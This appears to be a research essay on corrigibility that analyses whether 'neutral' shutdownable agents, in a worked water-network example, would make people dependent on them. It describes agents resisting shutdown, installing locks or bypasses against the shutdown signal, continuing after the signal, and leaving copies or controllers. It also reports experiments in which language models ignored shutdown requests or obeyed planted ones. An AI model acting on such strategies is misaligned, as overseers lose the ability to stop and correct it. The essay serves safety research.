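Neither set of experiments scored anything that happened after shutdown. The agents earned rewards only for coins they collected before a run ended, and nobody in the mazes could come to rely on them. The results therefore concern agents with truncated utility and provide no evidence about whether a neutral agent would maintain people's skills.

In the closest test, Cullen and colleagues gave their language models 100 prompts, each with two options. One was to influence a human overseer, which reduced oversight but had a higher expected reward. The other left oversight in place and had a higher reward for any given length of run. The ordinary models chose to influence the overseer 91 per cent of the time, and the DReST models 47 per cent.

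That is a large drop, but an agent with Neutrality would never have chosen to influence the overseer, since the other option was better at every length. You would expect a rate near one half if the model treated the prompt as another choice between a short run and a long one and picked at random. Cullen and colleagues leave tests of Neutrality+ to future work, so it isn't yet clear whether training on simple choices between lengths produces agents that refuse to give anything up for better odds.

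Dependence may be especially hard to include in this kind of training. A LessWrong post about the same project, *towards shutdownable agents*, suggests giving agents ways to affect how long they run that developers can easily record, such as asking for more time or spending resources to stay operational. An agent that takes over a task from people also affects how long it will run, but only through decisions that its overseers may make years later.

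Thornley and colleagues point out that the DReST discount can multiply any reward. In principle, then, developers could use it with a reward that counts what happens after shutdown. They would have to keep the simulation running after the agent had shut down, and include people in it who could forget how to do their jobs.

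## The neutral agent with the aftermath counted: what dependence costs it

Suppose developers train a neutral agent whose utility also counts what happens after shutdown. Its total utility for early shutdown then rises by 6 if the operators have kept up their skills and falls by 6 if those skills have lapsed. The totals for late shutdown don't change.

| | Total if shutdown is early | Total if shutdown is late | Sum | Does Neutrality alone rule it out? |
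|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 15 | 18 | 33 | |
| Takeover that lowers output | 2 | 16 | 18 | Yes |
| Takeover that leaves output unchanged | 3 | 18 | 21 | Yes |
| Takeover that raises output (Absorb) | 4 | 20 | 24 | No |

### When dependence brings no gain

The takeover that leaves output unchanged no longer ties with Keep. If shutdown comes early, the takeover is worth 3 and Keep is worth 15. If shutdown comes late, both are still worth 18. Keep is better at one length and no worse at the other, so a neutral agent always chooses it. An agent with ten such tasks would leave all ten with people, whereas before it would have taken over about five.

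This result holds no matter how bad the aftermath is or how likely early shutdown is. An expected-utility maximiser that counts the aftermath would take over the same work if doing so cut the chance of early shutdown to below one in ten.

But exact ties are rare, and Neutrality no longer rules out a takeover if it raises output even slightly in a long life. Most realistic cases therefore resemble Absorb, which is 11 worse than Keep if shutdown comes early and 2 better if it comes late.

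### The weight on early shutdown

Neutrality+ chooses by adding up the totals, and with equal weights Keep gets 33 to Absorb's 24. The maximiser chose Absorb because it expected early shutdown only one time in ten. The neutral agent may expect the same, but it doesn't use that probability to choose. If dependence cut the chance of early shutdown to one in a thousand, the sums would still be 33 and 24, so the agent can't avoid the loss by making people afraid to stop it.

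The neutral agent also has no reason to give anything up to run longer once people depend on it. Suppose it could make early shutdown less likely by giving up 1 unit in the first period. Its totals would fall from 4 to 3 and from 20 to 19, so it would decline. The maximiser would give up as much as 16 units to prevent a shutdown the overseers had already decided on.

Let *w* be the as-if probability of early shutdown. Keep is worth 15*w* + 18(1 − *w*) = 18 − 3*w*, and Absorb is worth 4*w* + 20(1 − *w*) = 20 − 16*w*. The agent chooses Keep only if *w* is above 2/13, or about 15 per cent.

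Overseers could deter the maximiser at the same figure by drawing lots to decide whether to shut it down, but only if they were willing to act on the result. The neutral agent's weight comes from training, so it deters the agent from making people depend on it even if the overseers would never shut it down.

The compensated agent fails here because it acts as if nobody will ever press the button, which is equivalent to setting *w* to 0. Thornley counts this as a weakness of Armstrong's and Holtman's designs. He points out that their agents would also make long-term investments even when people were almost certain to shut them down before the investments paid off.

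### The conflict with long-term work

Thornley nevertheless wants the as-if probability of early shutdown to be small. He compares a Neutrality+ agent to someone certain that they can't affect their chance of dying at any moment. If that chance is small, they will still make long-term investments. They may also put off writing a will. An agent that gives early shutdown little weight would neglect the operators' skills for much the same reason.

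The conflict is mild over two periods. Thornley's investment, which earns $3 late instead of $1 at once, is attractive whenever the weight *w* is below two thirds. An agent with a weight of 20 per cent would therefore make the investment and keep the operators practised.

The two aims diverge more when the agent can run for longer. Suppose it could run for many periods and people might shut it down after any of them, leaving the city to manage alone for one period until a replacement arrived. If the operators' skills have lapsed, that period is 12 units worse. The agent keeps the operators in practice only if 12 times the as-if probability of shutdown after each period exceeds the output it would gain per period by letting their skills lapse.

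| As-if probability of shutdown after each period | Most output per period the agent would forgo to keep people in practice | Return it needs on 1 unit invested for ten periods |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.12 | 1.11 |
| 5% | 0.6 | 1.67 |
| 10% | 1.2 | 2.87 |
| 20% | 2.4 | 9.31 |

Absorb gains 1 unit a period, so the weight has to be above 8.3 per cent to deter the agent from choosing it. At that weight, the agent would reject any ten-period investment that returned less than about 2.4 times what it put in, a threshold at which a water company would replace very few of its pipes.

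A small weight still protects people from disasters. If lapsed skills made the aftermath −600 instead of −6, an agent with a weight of 1 per cent would forgo up to about 6 units a period to prevent this, far more than Absorb offers. But the agent neglects moderate harm. That may be tolerable for one agent and one city, but less so if many agents each let a different skill lapse.

Too large a weight has the opposite effect. Suppose the agent could adjust pressure across the network every second, which would raise output to 11 units a period but leave operators no way to practise. In the two-period example, this would be worth 11 − 6 = 5 if shutdown came early and 22 if it came late. Suppose the overseers are satisfied with the agent and will stop it early only 5 per cent of the time, whatever it does. On average, the new method would then be worth 21.15 and Keep 17.85. With equal weights,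 however, the agent values them at 13.5 and 16.5, so it refuses the new method, which the city has good reason to want. Thorstad would presumably add the lost 3.3 units to the safety tax.

A sensible weight would be the chance that people would want to stop the agent if nobody depended on it. That chance was 50 per cent in the original example and is 5 per cent here. But developers set the weights in training, before they know all the tasks the agent will face, so any weight they choose will be too high for some tasks and too low for others.

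One way to reduce the conflict would be to keep the weight on early shutdown small and multiply the value of the aftermath. With a weight of 1 per cent, multiplying it by more than 8.3 would deter Absorb. The agent would then judge ordinary investments as Thornley intends, since these don't affect the aftermath. It could still refuse useful work that made people depend on it, but it wouldn't become short-sighted about everything else.

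### When early shutdown is good news

Neutrality and Neutrality+ both use the outcome the agent expects if it takes a certain action and is shut down at a certain time. The as-if probability is fixed, but the agent's action can change what it expects from a short life by changing the circumstances in which people are willing to shut it down.

Suppose a replacement system has a 10 per cent chance of being ready after period 1. If the operators' skills have lapsed, the overseers shut the agent down early only when the replacement is ready. The chance of early shutdown under Absorb is still 10 per cent, as in the original example, but the aftermath is much better. Say it is worth 5, slightly less than practised operators would achieve. Absorb is worth 10 + 5 = 15 if shutdown comes early and 20 if it comes late.

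With equal weights, Absorb now beats Keep by 35 to 33. Neutrality alone settles the choice, because Absorb matches Keep's 15 in a short life and scores 2 more in a long one. The agent would not choose Keep at any as-if probability below 1.

The agent is right about the aftermath, since people who wait for a replacement do avoid the damage. But they lose the freedom to stop the agent in the other nine cases out of ten, and the aftermath doesn't include that loss because no early shutdown happens in those cases.

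Selection can also make the aftermath worse than usual, if people who depend on an agent stop it only in emergencies. With an aftermath valued at −20, the weight needed to deter Absorb falls from about 15 to about 7 per cent. The deterrent is therefore stronger when shutdowns are sudden than when careful overseers plan them.

The overseers could weaken the selection effect by sometimes shutting the agent down at random. With equal weights, the agent would return to Keep if they did this in more than about 2.5 per cent of cases where no replacement was ready. With a weight of 20 per cent, they would have to do it in about 30 per cent of those cases, and a city seems very unlikely to agree to that.

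### Testing Thornley's replies

Thornley discusses a related case in which an agent treats the length of its life as evidence. If a paperclip-making agent allows shutdown, it makes 1 paperclip in a short life and 3 in a long one. If it resists, it makes none in a short life but expects to make 10 in a long one, because surviving after resisting would suggest that it is powerful. Neutrality doesn't settle this choice. With equal weights, Neutrality+ would favour resisting, by 10 to 4.

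He expects such cases to cause little trouble in practice, partly because an agent that allows shutdown and is still running also has encouraging evidence that people are willing to let it pursue its goals. He thinks this will usually matter more than evidence of power, because agents will be less sure of people's compliance than of their own abilities.

This reply has some force against dependence. If people can stop the agent freely and don't, they have probably found nothing wrong with it. Leaving it on is much weaker evidence of this when they depend on it. Suppose again that the agent has a hidden fault 5 per cent of the time, which makes the second period worth −100, and that overseers with practised operators always catch it. A long life under Keep is still worth 18. Under Absorb, the overseers act only when a replacement is ready, so 5 per cent of long lives include the fault. The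 second period is then worth 4.5 on average and the whole life 14.5. Absorb is now no better than Keep in a short life and 3.5 worse in a long one, so the agent chooses Keep.

This works only if the agent takes seriously the possibility that it is faulty. If its values are wrong, it may not regard the results as a fault.

Thornley also replies that surviving after very little resistance would be even stronger evidence of power. An agent that resists at all will therefore resist so weakly that it almost certainly fails. In his example, such weak resistance raises the chance of a long life by only 0.01 percentage points.

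Dependence seems to work the opposite way, because the more people rely on an agent, the more carefully they will wait for a replacement before stopping it. Suppose, leaving faults aside, that a partial takeover yields 9.5 units a period, and that the aftermath is worth 5 with a replacement and 0 without one. The overseers stop the agent early whenever a replacement is ready, which is 10 per cent of the time, and in another 20 per cent of cases they stop it without one. The average aftermath of early shutdown is then about 1.7, so the agent's total is 11.2 with early shutdown and 19 without it. These sum to 30.2, which is below both Keep (33) and the full takeover (35), so the agent has no reason to choose a partial takeover.

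Thornley also expects this kind of evidence to matter less as agents become better informed about themselves and people. That would help here if the agent could find out whether a replacement was coming. If it knew that no replacement was coming, it would expect an aftermath of −6 from any early shutdown under Absorb, and the 2/13 threshold would apply again. But operators' skills may lapse years before anyone knows what replacements will be available.

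Finally, he suggests making resistance less attractive to agents, for example by training them to be at least slightly averse to it. In the example with the replacement, deducting a little over 1 unit for each period in which the operators were out of practice would be enough to make the agent choose Keep again. But someone would have to measure the operators' skills, which counting the aftermath was supposed to make unnecessary.

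An agent might also create the selection effect deliberately. Thornley accepts that neutral agents can have a reason to commit in advance to resisting shutdown if they get good news. In his example, a coin toss will affect how much money an agent can make. The agent can raise its expected earnings in a long life from $2.50 to $3.33 by building a robot that will resist shutdown on its behalf after a favourable toss. It has to build the robot before it sees the toss, because afterwards it would no longer pay to resist.

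The water agent could install a lock that stops the overseers from sending the shutdown signal until a replacement is connected. With equal weights, it would prefer Absorb with the lock to Keep as long as the lock reduced its first-period output by less than 1 unit. This is shutdown avoidance, because the lock's purpose is to prevent some shutdowns. The agent would gain from the lock only because it counts the aftermath, so a truncated neutral agent would gain nothing from it.

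Thornley replies that such commitments use up resources, and that the ones that use the fewest are likely to be easy to see, so people can shut the agent down when they notice. This reply is persuasive for a robot built to fight off the overseers, but engineers might well welcome the lock as a safety feature.

### An agent that cares about something else

So far we have assumed that the agent values what happens after its shutdown as the city does. An agent that cares only about paperclips would count only paperclips, so it would see no loss in a failing water supply and might even gain from one.

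Suppose the paperclip-maker's machines can keep running after its early shutdown until somebody dismantles them. Practised operators have time to dismantle them at once. Operators whose skills have lapsed are too busy with the water supply, so the machines make another 5 units of paperclips. The takeover considered here lowers paperclip output from 9 to 8 units a period.

| | Total if shutdown is early | Total if shutdown is late |
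|---|---|---|
| Keep, truncated | 9 | 18 |
| Takeover that lowers output, truncated | 8 | 16 |
| Keep, aftermath counted | 9 | 18 |
| Takeover that lowers output, aftermath counted | 13 | 16 |

With truncated utility, the neutral paperclip-maker never chooses this takeover. With the aftermath counted, it chooses the takeover whenever the as-if probability of early shutdown is above one third. Equal weights lead it to give up output in order to leave people helpless, although the same weights led the well-meaning agent to protect people's skills.

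Thornley claims that POST keeps agents shutdownable almost regardless of their other preferences, as long as they don't value resisting shutdown for its own sake. The example is consistent with this, because the paperclip-maker makes people helpless to protect its machines but still wouldn't give up a paperclip just to run for longer. But his claim doesn't extend to the deterrent against dependence, which requires the agent to care about the people it leaves behind. In the cases POST is meant for, where developers have failed to align the agent, counting the aftermath could do harm.

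But the agent doesn't need to be perfectly aligned. If it cared about the city's aftermath only a fraction as much as it should, but was otherwise like the original water agent, it would still choose Keep under equal weights as long as that fraction was above one quarter. With an aftermath of −600, half a per cent would be enough. If Thorstad is right about how well capable systems will grasp morality, this much concern for people is a modest requirement. Developers who doubt that might prefer to leave utility truncated, and protect people's skills some other way, until they know more about what the agent values.

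### Scoring what happens after shutdown

Developers could count the aftermath in training by scoring what happens in the simulation after shutdown and adding that score to the reward for the agent's last action.

Negative scores are a problem for the DReST reward function, though. It applies a smaller multiplier to run lengths the agent has chosen often, which encourages variety only if rewards are positive. For example, two runs might each score −1, with a multiplier of 0.9 for another long run and 1.11 for a short one. The long run would then receive −0.9 and the short one −1.11, so the agent does better by choosing the long run again.

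Developers could fix this by rescaling the scores so that the worst result for each length counts as 0 and the best as 1. But if the early-shutdown totals range from −590 to 15, one unit of output changes the reward by less than 0.002, and the agent may learn its ordinary work very slowly. Developers could also cap the harm that counts, but this would teach the agent to treat a disaster like a moderate setback.

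Cullen and colleagues note that a rough estimate of the divisor in the DReST formula is enough to make the agent vary its choice of length. A rough estimate of the aftermath would be less useful, because the score has to distinguish people who can manage without the agent from people who can't.

The gambles that Thornley would use to set the as-if probability of early shutdown should include aftermaths as well as sums of money, because an agent that has only compared sums of money may not apply the same scale to a week without clean water.

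In a small first experiment, researchers could add a second player to the mazes, who takes over when the agent's run ends and can collect coins only after some practice. The agent could take every coin itself or leave a few for the second player to practise on, and its score would include whatever the second player collected later. Mazes where leaving coins makes no difference to the agent's own total would test the tie-breaking result, and mazes where it lowers that total would test the trade-off between short and long lives.

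Researchers could also adapt the prompts that Cullen and colleagues wrote for language models by adding a sentence to each option about how people fare afterwards. This would take little effort and would show whether a model can learn to weigh consequences described to it, although a deployed agent would have to predict those consequences itself.

Records of real shutdowns would be a poor basis for scoring the agent. If people stop the agents they depend on only when a replacement is ready, the records will suggest that dependence does little harm, and an agent trained on them would learn to expect a good aftermath. Short trial shutdowns on randomly chosen days would measure the harm more fairly. They would also let developers score the agent without waiting years for a real shutdown. The agent might respond by keeping just one crew in practice for the trials, so the overseers would need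 to vary who was on duty and what went wrong in each trial.

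## The neutral agent with the aftermath counted: reasons to carry on after the signal

A neutral agent that counts the aftermath can have a reason to keep the people who run the water network practised. This would help little if the same concern for the city made the agent resist shutdown. Under Absorb, its total is 4 if shutdown comes early and 20 if it comes late. The difference is 16, the same as the expected-utility maximiser's stake, so the neutral agent might seem to have as much to gain from staying on.

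### Why a bad aftermath needn't bring back shutdown avoidance

An agent with POST compares the 4 with the totals of other short lives and the 20 with those of other long ones, but it doesn't rank the 4 against the 20. Even with an early total of −590, it wouldn't give up 1 unit for a better chance of a long life.

Thornley's trajectories end at shutdown, so developers would have to extend them to record what happens afterwards. Length would still be the number of timesteps before shutdown. Two trajectories could then have the same length but different aftermaths, and the agent could prefer one because of its aftermath. POST allows this because it puts almost no limits on preferences between trajectories of the same length.

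The agent might still warn the overseers that the operators are out of practice. If the warning led them to call in outside engineers before shutting it down, the aftermath would improve and so would the early total. The agent would have no reason to give the warning just to stay on.

All this assumes that carrying on gives the agent a longer life, which depends on how its developers define shutdown.

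### When the signal arrives

Thornley defines shutdown as receiving a signal, so an accident lowers his rubbish-collecting robot's utility without making shutdown come sooner. The robot therefore has a reason to avoid cars.

But under this definition, the signal also fixes the length of the agent's life. If the signal arrives after period 1, the water agent's life has length 1 whether it then switches itself off or carries on running the network. The two options have the same length, so the agent can rank them.

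| After an early signal | Obey | Carry on | Gain from carrying on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep, truncated | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Absorb, truncated | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Keep, aftermath counted | 15 | 18 | 3 |
| Absorb, aftermath counted | 4 | 20 | 16 |

If the agent counts the aftermath, it stands to gain as much from carrying on as the maximiser does. After the signal, only one length is still possible, and a neutral agent always chooses the option it prefers at that length, so it carries on. Technically its shutdown has already happened, but that won't reassure overseers who want it to stop.

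Thornley's proof that neutral agents don't resist shutdown doesn't cover this case, because the only way of allowing shutdown is 16 units worse at the only length still possible.

The truncated agent gains nothing by either carrying on or obeying, so it might choose at random. If developers counted its response to the signal but nothing after that, a tiny reward for obeying would be enough. The agent that counts the aftermath would need a reward above 16 under Absorb, or above 610 if the aftermath were −600.

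An agent that expects to ignore the signal also has no reason to keep the operators' skills up. Its totals at both lengths become 18 under Keep and 20 under Absorb, so it chooses Absorb whatever its as-if probability of early shutdown. In this case, counting the aftermath neither deters dependence nor leaves the agent willing to stop.

People may still be able to cut the agent's power, so let *s* be the probability that it succeeds in carrying on if it tries. The early total is 15 + 3*s* under Keep and 4 + 16*s* under Absorb. With equal weights, the agent chooses Keep if *s* is below 9/13, or about 69 per cent. Above 11/13, or about 85 per cent, Absorb is better at both lengths, so the weights no longer matter.

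In an earlier account of his proposal, Thornley describes a button whose signal shuts the agent down immediately. Such an agent can't choose to disobey, but it may be able to prepare before the signal arrives. Suppose that under Absorb it can install a bypass that lets it keep running after a signal, but loses 1 unit of output in period 1 by doing so. If its length is still counted only up to the signal, its totals change from 4 and 20 to 19 and 19, so with equal weights it installs the bypass.

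The neutral agent would give up almost 8 units for the bypass, whereas the maximiser would give up at most 1.6 because it expects early shutdown only one time in ten. A high as-if probability of early shutdown encourages the agent to protect people's skills, but once those skills have lapsed, it also gives the agent more reason to prepare to disobey. If the bypass takes less than 3.5 units, the agent would rather take over the operators' work and install the bypass than keep the operators in practice and go without it.

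### Measuring a life by when the agent stops

Developers could instead measure length by when the agent stops running. Carrying on after a signal would then increase the length, so the 16 units would no longer be a reason to disobey.

However, the rubbish-collecting robot would lose its reason to be careful. It gets 4 units if it crosses at once and survives, but only 3 if it waits. Under the new definition, being hit ends its life early. Suppose that even if it waits, there is a tiny chance that a car hits it straight away. The two options are then equally bad if its life is short, and crossing at once is better if it is long, so a neutral robot crosses at once.

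The water agent would neglect its own maintenance for the same reason. Suppose that under Absorb, a service reduces output by 1 unit in period 1 and cuts the chance of a breakdown before period 2 from 50 to 1 per cent. If a breakdown ends the agent's life, the service lowers its totals for a short and a long life from 4 and 20 to 3 and 19, so the agent skips it. If only the signal ends its life and the agent always obeys it, the service raises the total for a long life from 12 to about 18.8, which easily makes up for the unit lost in a short one.

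The agent wouldn't do much to prevent its own breakdown, but it would still have a reason to prepare people for one. A breakdown, like a shutdown, would end its operation early and have an aftermath.

A combined definition, on which the agent's life lasts until it has both received the signal and stopped, might avoid both problems. If a car hits the robot at the first timestep and the signal arrives at the fifth, the robot's life is as long as it would have been had it waited safely, so it has a reason to wait. A water agent that carries on after an early signal has a longer life than one that obeys, so it has no preference between carrying on and obeying.

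That alone doesn't make the agent obey the signal. Thornley expects neutral agents to allow shutdown because resisting uses up resources, which is plausible if they have to build defences. But carrying on with a task may take no more effort than stopping. Developers would therefore need to apply a small deduction for carrying on after the signal, so that carrying on was slightly worse than stopping at every length.

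The size of the deduction needed depends on what the agent expects to happen if it tries to stop and can't. Neutrality+ gives this outcome the full weight of a long life, however unlikely it is. If the agent would keep running the network normally, any deduction is enough. If it would sit idle but remain switched on, obeying is worth 4 even in a long life, and with equal weights the deduction has to exceed 8. Developers could avoid this requirement by counting an idle agent as stopped.

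Cullen and colleagues suggest letting agents produce a special output that ends a run, which would give developers a clear record of when an agent chose to stop. To train an agent on the combined definition, developers would also need runs in which it could carry on after receiving a signal.

### Leaving a replacement behind

An agent that obeys the signal can still arrange for its work to continue. Suppose it has taken over the operators' work. In period 1, it can give up half a unit of output to write handover instructions, or 1 unit to build an automatic controller that runs the network after its shutdown. The instructions raise the value of the aftermath of early shutdown from −6 to 0, and the controller raises it to 8.

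| | Total if shutdown is early | Total if shutdown is late | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 15 | 18 | 33 |
| Absorb | 4 | 20 | 24 |
| Absorb with handover instructions | 9.5 | 19.5 | 29 |
| Absorb with a controller | 17 | 19 | 36 |

The controller takes 1 unit once, while keeping people in practice takes 1 unit every period. The controller is better than Keep at both lengths, so Neutrality alone is enough to favour it. With equal weights, even a controller that did slightly worse than practised operators would be preferable, as long as the aftermath was worth more than 5.

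If the agent can't build a controller, it prefers writing instructions to keeping people in practice when its as-if probability of early shutdown is below about 21 per cent. Below about 8 per cent, it does neither.

The controller keeps the water running, but people still can't run the network themselves. That may not matter if they shut the agent down to install a newer model. But if they shut it down because they suspected a fault, they would now have to trust a controller it had built.

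Thornley considers whether a neutral agent might create other agents that resist shutdown. He replies that the agent's easiest option is to copy itself, and that exact copies would also be neutral. To make a capable agent that wasn't neutral, it would probably have to set up a training process, and it would then have its own problem of getting the new agent to do what it wanted. He also thinks people could watch for this more easily than for every possible kind of resistance.

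These replies seem right about successors that would fight to stay on, but an agent that cares about the aftermath doesn't need such a successor. It could leave an exact copy to run the network. The copy would accept shutdown when its own signal arrived, but it would also count the aftermath, so it would have the same reason to leave another copy. Even if every copy were neutral, the city might never get its water supply back under human control. Watching for agents that aren't neutral wouldn't help with these copies, or with a simple controller, which needs no training and has no preferences.

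A truncated neutral agent wouldn't give up any output to leave a replacement, because work done after its shutdown adds nothing to its utility. It might still make copies to help it while it was running, and people would have to shut those down too.

An agent that doubts itself might be less willing to leave a copy. Suppose again that a hidden fault would make the second period worth −100, and that the overseers always shut down a faulty agent after period 1. An exact copy would have the same fault. If *f* is the probability that an early shutdown was due to a fault, the copy's work is worth 10 − 110*f* on average. If making the copy takes 1 unit, the agent prefers Keep when *f* is above about 4.5 per cent. This deterrent works only if the agent would recognise the fault.

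*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), which restates the conditions set by Soares and colleagues, requires any successors that an agent builds to respect shutdown commands. The series of copies meets this requirement, since each copy obeys. To stop the series, overseers would need a signal that reached every copy at once. Or developers could count the copies' running time as part of the agent's life, so that POST removed any preference for continuing through copies. They would then have to decide what counts as a copy. A duplicate of the agent clearly should count and a well-trained operator shouldn't, but a controller that the agent designed is harder to classify.

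### Arranging shutdown for a convenient time

Soares and colleagues showed that an agent can "manage the news" by arranging for its shutdown to depend on something it will learn later. Thornley gives an example in which a robot resists shutdown after a favourable coin toss.

Without the robot, people shut the agent down early after four fifths of favourable tosses, so long lives include all the unfavourable tosses but only a fifth of the favourable ones. With the robot, long lives include four fifths of the favourable tosses. The robot doesn't make a favourable toss more likely, but it raises the average value of a long life by about 83 cents without lowering that of a short one.

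With equal weights, the agent would spend up to about 42 cents on the robot. In one version of the example, Thornley sets the robot's price at $1, and the agent doesn't build it. Because a neutral agent ignores the chance of getting caught, it would also choose a conspicuous robot for 50 cents over a hidden one for $1.

Some hidden commitments might still take little effort to make. Thornley expects the agent to use these mainly to shut itself down unless it gets the best news. This raises the average value of its longer lives, and the agent doesn't resist anyone by doing it, so he considers it fairly harmless.

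It is less harmless if the news concerns the aftermath. Suppose the water agent has kept the operators in practice, and the aftermath of early shutdown is worth 8 on days when they are fully staffed and 4 on days when they are short-staffed. Both kinds of day are equally likely, and the overseers shut the agent down early half the time, regardless of staffing. The agent could install a trigger that shuts it down early whenever the operators are fully staffed, or a lock that blocks early shutdown whenever they are short-staffed.

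| | Chance of early shutdown | Total if shutdown is early | Total if shutdown is late | Sum | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No arrangement | 50% | 15 | 18 | 33 | 16.5 |
| Trigger | 75% | 15.67 | 18 | 33.67 | 16.25 |
| Lock | 25% | 17 | 18 | 35 | 17.75 |

With equal weights, the agent prefers either arrangement to none. The trigger makes the city slightly worse off on average, because the agent runs the network better than even a full staff of operators would. The agent still favours the trigger because it improves the average short life.

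The lock is more attractive, and the agent would give up almost 1 unit of output in period 1 to install it. Like the lock that waits for a replacement, this lock is a form of shutdown avoidance. On short-staffed days, nobody could stop the agent early, no matter what had gone wrong with it.

Thornley's agent can make its long lives better on average by accepting shutdown after bad news. If an agent counts what happens after shutdown, it can make its short lives better on average by avoiding shutdown when the aftermath would be bad.

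The agent has to make these arrangements in advance, because it won't give anything up to block the signal once a short-staffed day arrives. Overseers could therefore prevent much of the problem by keeping the agent away from the equipment that sends and carries the signal. They would also have to be wary of its advice, since a rule against shutdown on short-staffed days sounds sensible but would have the same effect as the lock.

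### What language models do when told to stop

Experiments show that some language models carry on with a task after a shutdown notice, but not whether concern for people could be a reason. In the maths experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, Grok 4 resisted shutdown 72 per cent of the time even after being told to comply.

Thorstad reports that telling Grok 4 to allow shutdown even if it interfered with the task reduced its rate of resistance only to 67 per cent. Telling it that this instruction took priority over all others reduced the rate to 2 per cent. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), most models also resisted more when Schlatter and colleagues moved the instruction from the user's message to the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions.

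*Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, the DeepMind team's follow-up, attributes the original resistance to ambiguous instructions and conflicting goals. Clearer instructions removed the resistance, but the team doesn't claim they would work in every setting. Thorstad adds that the resistance also disappeared when the models learned that a more capable system would replace them. This may have been because the replacement would continue the work, but the experiment wasn't designed to test that explanation.

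Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, tested seven models in a situation more like the water agent's after the signal. They took records of software tasks, inserted a shutdown request partway through and asked each model to respond. The models could check whether the request carried a trusted operator's signature. Across 63,000 tests, the models did not comply in 0.8 per cent of cases on one set of benchmark tasks, 3.6 per cent on a second and 1.4 per cent on a set of recorded sessions with real developers. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate, 11.7 per cent on the second benchmark, while GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3 per cent on all three sets.

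In the recorded sessions, about 61 per cent of non-compliant responses came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. In one benchmark test, Kimi K3 verified a request but asked to postpone shutdown because it had completed its fix but not yet submitted it. Such explanations suggest that unfinished work can be a reason to carry on, although they don't establish the models' motives.

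When the researchers removed the signature check, non-compliance rose in most cases, reaching 47.5 per cent for Qwen on the second benchmark. In 77 per cent of the non-compliant responses, the model neither stopped nor formally postponed or refused shutdown. It usually continued the task. This supports the worry that carrying on may take no special effort.

Models can also stop too easily. Biyani and colleagues planted unauthorised shutdown requests in files and query results that the models read during their tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases, while Qwen never did. If a city's water supply depended on an agent that stopped this readily, anyone who could plant a message might be able to cut off the water.

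The researchers acknowledge that they tested only how models respond to a request to stop, so an agent that manipulated its operator into never sending one would count as fully compliant. An agent would also count as compliant if people couldn't manage without it and so never asked it to stop.

No published experiment appears to vary how much harm shutdown would do to people, though a limited search may have missed one. Thorstad notes that the task used by Schlatter and colleagues involved no significant harm. The six requests used by Biyani and colleagues vary the wording and the reason for stopping, such as a cancelled task or a nearly exhausted budget, but not the consequences for people who rely on the agent.

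*Existential Indifference* (2026) describes a benchmark by Migliarini and colleagues that may be the nearest comparison. A model decides whether a new system should replace an existing one, sometimes playing the existing system and sometimes the new one. The benchmark counts it as self-preservation if the model invents switching costs when it would be replaced but dismisses equivalent costs when it would be the replacement.

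Researchers could use a similar comparison to study dependence. They could add a sentence to a recorded task saying whether people can manage without the agent, send the model a shutdown request, and also ask it whether a different system in the same position should stop. If the model carried on more often when people depended on it, and recommended the same for the other system, it would be behaving as if it counted what happens after shutdown. If it made this exception only for itself, people's dependence would look more like an excuse to keep running.

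## A requirement that shutdown leave people no worse off

Even if an agent counts what happens after shutdown, a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh it. With equal weights, the neutral agent preferred Keep to Absorb by 33 to 24. If taking over the operators' work yielded 14 units a period instead of 10, Absorb's totals would be 8 and 28. Their sum, 36, exceeds Keep's 33, so the agent would let the operators' skills lapse. Designers could instead require an acceptable outcome after shutdown. The agent would then choose only among options that meet this requirement, however much more the other options would produce.

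### Obedience, vigilance and caution

*Human Control* contains a requirement of this kind. Carey and Everitt write *H* = 0 for a shutdown request, *S* = 0 for shutdown, *U* for the human's utility and *U*₀ for the utility she would get if the agent shut down. They call the agent's behaviour "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions.

- Obedience: P(*S* = 0 | do(*H* = 0)) = 1. The agent is certain to shut down if someone asks. The "do" means that the request is imposed from outside, so the condition also covers requests that the human would never normally make.
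- Vigilance: if E[*U* | what she knows] < E[*U*₀ | what she knows], then *H* = 0. The human asks for shutdown whenever she expects to do better with the agent off. The agent has to ensure that this always holds.
- Caution: E[*U*₀] ≥ 0. If the agent shut down in every case, her average utility would be at least 0.

Carey and Everitt include caution because an agent could otherwise avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. Suppose, for example, that the water network's overseers discover a fault that makes the second period worth −5. Under Keep, carrying on gives a total of 4 and shutdown gives 15, so vigilant overseers have to ask for shutdown. Under Absorb, carrying on gives 5 and shutdown gives 4, so vigilant overseers can leave the faulty agent running.

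A shutdown-instructable agent is provably beneficial, meaning that the human's expected utility is at least 0. Whenever she expects shutdown to be better, she asks for it and the agent complies. Otherwise, carrying on is at least as good as shutdown. Her expected utility is therefore at least what it would be if the agent always shut down, which is 0 or more under the caution requirement.

Vigilance is judged by what the human knows, so losing knowledge doesn't count as a failure of vigilance. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance of a hidden fault that makes the second period worth −100, and that overseers whose skills have lapsed can't detect it. Under Absorb, they expect 4.5 from a second period and −6 from shutdown, so they count as vigilant even if they never ask for shutdown. If they were equally ignorant under Keep, they would expect 3.55 from a second period and 6 from shutdown, and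 would have to ask for shutdown every time. Only caution prevents an agent from leaving people both unable to notice faults and afraid to act on them.

### Worse off than what?

Caution compares shutdown with 0, but Carey and Everitt note that designers can set the zero point wherever they like. In the water network, whether Absorb is acceptable depends on where they set it. The table includes the handover instructions and automatic controller from the previous section, which the agent could leave behind under Absorb.

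| Requirement on early shutdown | Keep | Absorb | Absorb with instructions | Absorb with a controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole run worth at least 0 | Passes (15) | Passes (4) | Passes (9.5) | Passes (17) |
| Whole run at least as good as never having had the agent (12) | Passes (15) | Fails (4) | Fails (9.5) | Passes (17) |
| Aftermath worth at least 0 | Passes (6) | Fails (−6) | Passes (0) | Passes (8) |
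| Aftermath at least as good as never having had the agent (6) | Passes (6) | Fails (−6) | Fails (0) | Passes (8) |

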